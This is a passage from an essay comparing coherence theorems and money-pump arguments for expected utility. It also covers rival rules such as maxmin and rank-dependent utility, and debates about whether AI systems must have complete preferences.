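
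| Argument | Completeness | Transitivity | Independence or separability | Continuity | Are probabilities given? | Are utilities given? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Assumed | Assumed | Independence assumed | Assumed | Yes | No | Expected utility |
| Savage | Assumed | Assumed | Sure-thing principle assumed | Assumed, as fine division | No | No | Expected utility |
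| Bolker–Jeffrey | Assumed | Assumed | Averaging and impartiality assumed | Assumed | No | No | Expected utility |
| Complete class theorem | Built in | Built in | Built in for known odds | Built in | Only for observations and randomizing | Yes | Expected utility for some prior |
| Gustafsson's full series of money pumps | Argued for | Argued for | Independence argued for, separability assumed | Argued for, without a sure loss | Yes | No | Expected utility |
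| Money pump against cycles | Not needed | Not needed | Separability assumed | Not needed | No | No | No cycles |
| Dutch books | Built in | Built in | Values of bets add up | Built in | No | Money stands in | Probability only |
| Cox | Built in | Built in | Not needed | Built in | No | No | Probability only |

The arguments differ most in what they assume. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that an agent starts out with probabilities, and the complete class theorem assumes utilities. Someone who doubts either assumption can turn to Savage, who reaches the same conclusion without it. This agreement is evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on these assumptions. Dropping continuity also changes little, since probabilities and utilities remain but may be infinitely large or small.

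Every argument that reaches expected utility uses completeness, but only Gustafsson's series also argues for it. The case that capable agents must have complete preferences therefore depends on his money pumps and Yudkowsky's shorter version of them. *There are no coherence theorems* suggests that if Gustafsson's other money pumps fail without completeness, earlier and less careful ones do too. No single result makes the rest unnecessary. *Let's look for coherence theorems* formalizes the claim that only expected utility maximizers avoid dominated strategies, and proves it false in general.

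Carlsmith mentions another attempt, by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran in 2014, to derive something like expected utility without a representation theorem. His approach seems to produce an incomplete ranking, as one would expect if completeness must be assumed.

Gustafsson's series also relies on separability twice, once for completeness and once for independence. He needs both arguments to succeed, so the shared premise raises the chance that the series works, whereas it would lower that chance if one sound argument were enough. Suppose separability has a probability of 0.6 and each argument also needs something else with a probability of 0.9. Each argument then has a 0.54 chance of being sound. The chance that both are sound would be only 0.29 if they were unrelated, but it is 0.6 × 0.9² ≈ 0.49 because they share separability.

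Some of the premises get their credibility from the conclusion. Carlsmith quotes Jeffrey's admission that the impartiality axiom is there because the theorem needs it, and that the plausibility of the result justifies it. Such an axiom can show how expected utility fits together, but it can't give anyone who doubts expected utility a reason to accept it.

The two arguments that support only probability are a better example of diversity. Dutch book arguments are about losing money, but Cox's theorem doesn't involve bets, so someone who doubts the betting argument can still accept the theorem. Together, the two support probability more strongly than either does alone. However, both start by giving each proposition a single number.

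Kosoy's evidence from control theory, learning theory and game theory is the most independent of the axioms, because it depends on what those theories achieve. It also gives the least support to completeness, since parts of game theory and learning theory work without that axiom.

### What the rivals have

Yudkowsky also claims that no competitor of expected utility has anything like its family of theorems. This is no longer convincing for representation theorems, since the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved one in 1989 for maxmin expected utility, the worst-case rule that infra-Bayesianism uses in its simplest form. They keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, and require that one option be at least as good as another if it does at least as well in every state. They apply independence only when the third option gives the same result in every state. Their new axiom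 is that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. An agent that satisfies these axioms acts as though it followed the maxmin rule with one utility function and a set of probability distributions.

Rank-dependent utility theories, which include Buchak's rule, have similar results. John Quiggin gave axioms for a version with known probabilities in 1982. Schmeidler's related 1989 theorem applies independence only among options that share the same order of states from best to worst. A bet on heads and a bet on tails have opposite orders, so the axiom doesn't cover mixtures of the two, in which one bet can insure against the other.

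Arguments from avoided loss are harder to match. The closest one for maxmin comes from the theory of lower previsions. A lower prevision is the highest price at which someone will buy a gamble, and they may want more than that to sell it. The statistician Peter Walley showed in 1991 that a person's buying prices are consistent and avoid a sure loss if and only if each price is the gamble's lowest expected value across some set of probability distributions. This is the maxmin formula, derived from the same kind of requirement as in a Dutch book argument. In *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, Wheeler (2021) replies to two statisticians who had found that new information can have troubling effects on sets of probabilities. Wheeler says the theory avoids all of these effects except one, called dilation.

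Dilation shows why a good rule for setting buying prices may be a bad rule for choosing. Suppose coin 1 is fair, and the chance that coin 2 lands heads is somewhere between 30% and 70%. A maxmin agent will pay $0.49 for a ticket that pays $1 if coin 1 lands heads. Someone then tosses both coins and tells the agent only whether they match. If they match, the chance that coin 1 landed heads becomes the chance that coin 2 did, which is anywhere from 30% to 70%. If they don't match, the range is the same. Either way, an agent that updates each distribution and applies the maxmin rule afresh now values the ticket at $0.30 and will sell it for $0.31, for a certain loss of $0.18.

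Someone who treats $0.30 only as a buying price has a selling price of $0.70, and so keeps the ticket, but has a preferential gap between the two prices. In this case, avoiding a sure loss favors an agent with incomplete preferences over a maxmin agent, which ranks everything by its worst case. The maxmin agent could also avoid the loss by planning ahead and sticking to the plan, or by updating as an infra-Bayesian does.

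In 2002 Enrico Diecidue and Peter Wakker adapted the Dutch book argument to support rank-dependent utility by letting the bookmaker combine only bets that rank the states in the same order. Avoiding a sure loss then leads to a rank-dependent rule in which the weights of heads and tails need not sum to 1. A real bookmaker wouldn't follow this restriction. If someone buys and sells tickets that pay $1 on heads and on tails at $0.40 each, whatever else they hold, the bookmaker can buy one of each for $0.80 and collect $1 however the coin lands.

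Petersen has proved that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses in decision problems they understand. This shows that their preferences are safe, but it doesn't show that an agent with any other preferences would lose out. The arguments for expected utility are meant to show that agents who don't maximize it are at risk, and they need the disputed premises to do so. An expected utility maximizer does have the practical advantage that it can avoid sure losses without remembering past offers or committing itself to a plan. Yudkowsky is right that fewer theorems support expected utility's rivals, but this is partly because economists have studied expected utility for longer.

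### Two overall assessments

Carlsmith, who works through much of the family in a series of four essays, finds it "pretty compelling" as a whole. He starts by rejecting the common argument that maximizing expected utility gives the best results in the long run. Some choices, such as which career to pursue, don't come up often enough, and repetition may not help even when they do. If a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives depends on the same unknown digits of pi each time, a person who takes the gamble every day may never save anyone. He therefore wants arguments that apply to a single choice, which the theorems provide.

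He gives some of the theorems more weight than others. He finds Savage's particularly powerful because it assumes neither probabilities nor utilities, while he only partly understands Cox's. He lists serious weaknesses in the complete class theorem but still counts it as a point in favor. He knows of no alternative as attractive, though he says he hasn't looked closely. He leaves open exactly how much support the theorems give, and what to do about infinite stakes or tiny chances of enormous ones. He considers it an empirical question how much it helps people to think explicitly in terms of expected utility.

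In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) are much more critical. They first object to completeness, following Thornley and Petersen but going further. Thornley's post takes no position on whether rational agents must satisfy the axioms, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the success of his policy and Petersen's rule also casts doubt on separability as a requirement of rationality. They add that many decision theorists ask only that an agent's preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that someone could fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other axioms.

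They also argue that an agent might be unable to follow the coherence arguments even if the arguments worked. They cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara, who showed that for some simple classes of utility function an agent can compute its choices reasonably quickly, but that for a large class of others it can't quickly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent with one of these harder utility functions can approximately maximize its utility, or it can satisfy the axioms by giving up on doing even approximately well by its original utility function. They add that even without computational limits, expected utility alone would be little help in predicting what an AI system will do. For prediction, they would rather study training methods, economic and evolutionary pressures, or the limits of computation.

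A note in their paper also bears on whether competition will make AI systems coherent. They cite the economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv, who argued in 2007 that competitive markets protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility. If many traders compete for such customers, they bid away the profit from exploiting them, though a trader with no competitors could still exploit them.

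These objections have the same weakness as Yudkowsky's spotlights, because they don't all support the same conclusion. The completeness objection is about what rationality requires, the computation objection is about what real agents can do, and the prediction objection is about what observers can learn. The completeness objection also depends on Thornley's and Petersen's work, so it shouldn't count as a separate result. Many of expected utility's rivals are also hard to compute. A maxmin agent, for instance, has to calculate expected utilities for a set of distributions.

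Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues may be about the completeness axiom, which Carlsmith says he tends to like. Two people who agree about everything else in a family of arguments could still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about a shared premise. In the earlier example, raising the probability of the shared premise to 0.95 gives a 94% chance that at least one of the three arguments is sound, while lowering it to 0.3 gives 30%. The two sides are also partly answering different questions, since Carlsmith asks how people should choose and deliberately leaves aside what the theorems imply about AI.

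### Doubting a premise without a replacement

Kosoy demands that critics of expected utility offer a better theory. This is reasonable advice about which formalism to use, since knowing that completeness is doubtful does little to help a researcher prove a regret bound.

It is less reasonable as a rule about what to believe. From 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, but they had no satisfactory replacement until Einstein's in 1915. They were right to go on using Newton's theory for almost everything, but the lack of a better theory would have been a bad reason to insist that Newton's was correct about Mercury.

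Kosoy's own work similarly addressed a flaw that researchers could see before anyone knew how to fix it. She told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that infra-Bayesianism is meant to deal with cases where none of the hypotheses being considered is true.

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic made a version of Kosoy's demand. The critic found completeness quite reasonable and wanted a concrete example of a powerful, useful system without it. Another commenter thought that defenders of completeness had more to explain, because few of the possible preference patterns are complete. There are 541 ways to rank five options completely, allowing ties, and 6,942 transitive patterns if the agent may also leave pairs unranked. Defenders therefore need some reason to expect minds to have complete preferences, and a theorem that assumes completeness can't provide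 one. The ratio of the two counts, about 8%, isn't the probability of completeness, since neither evolution nor training picks preferences at random.
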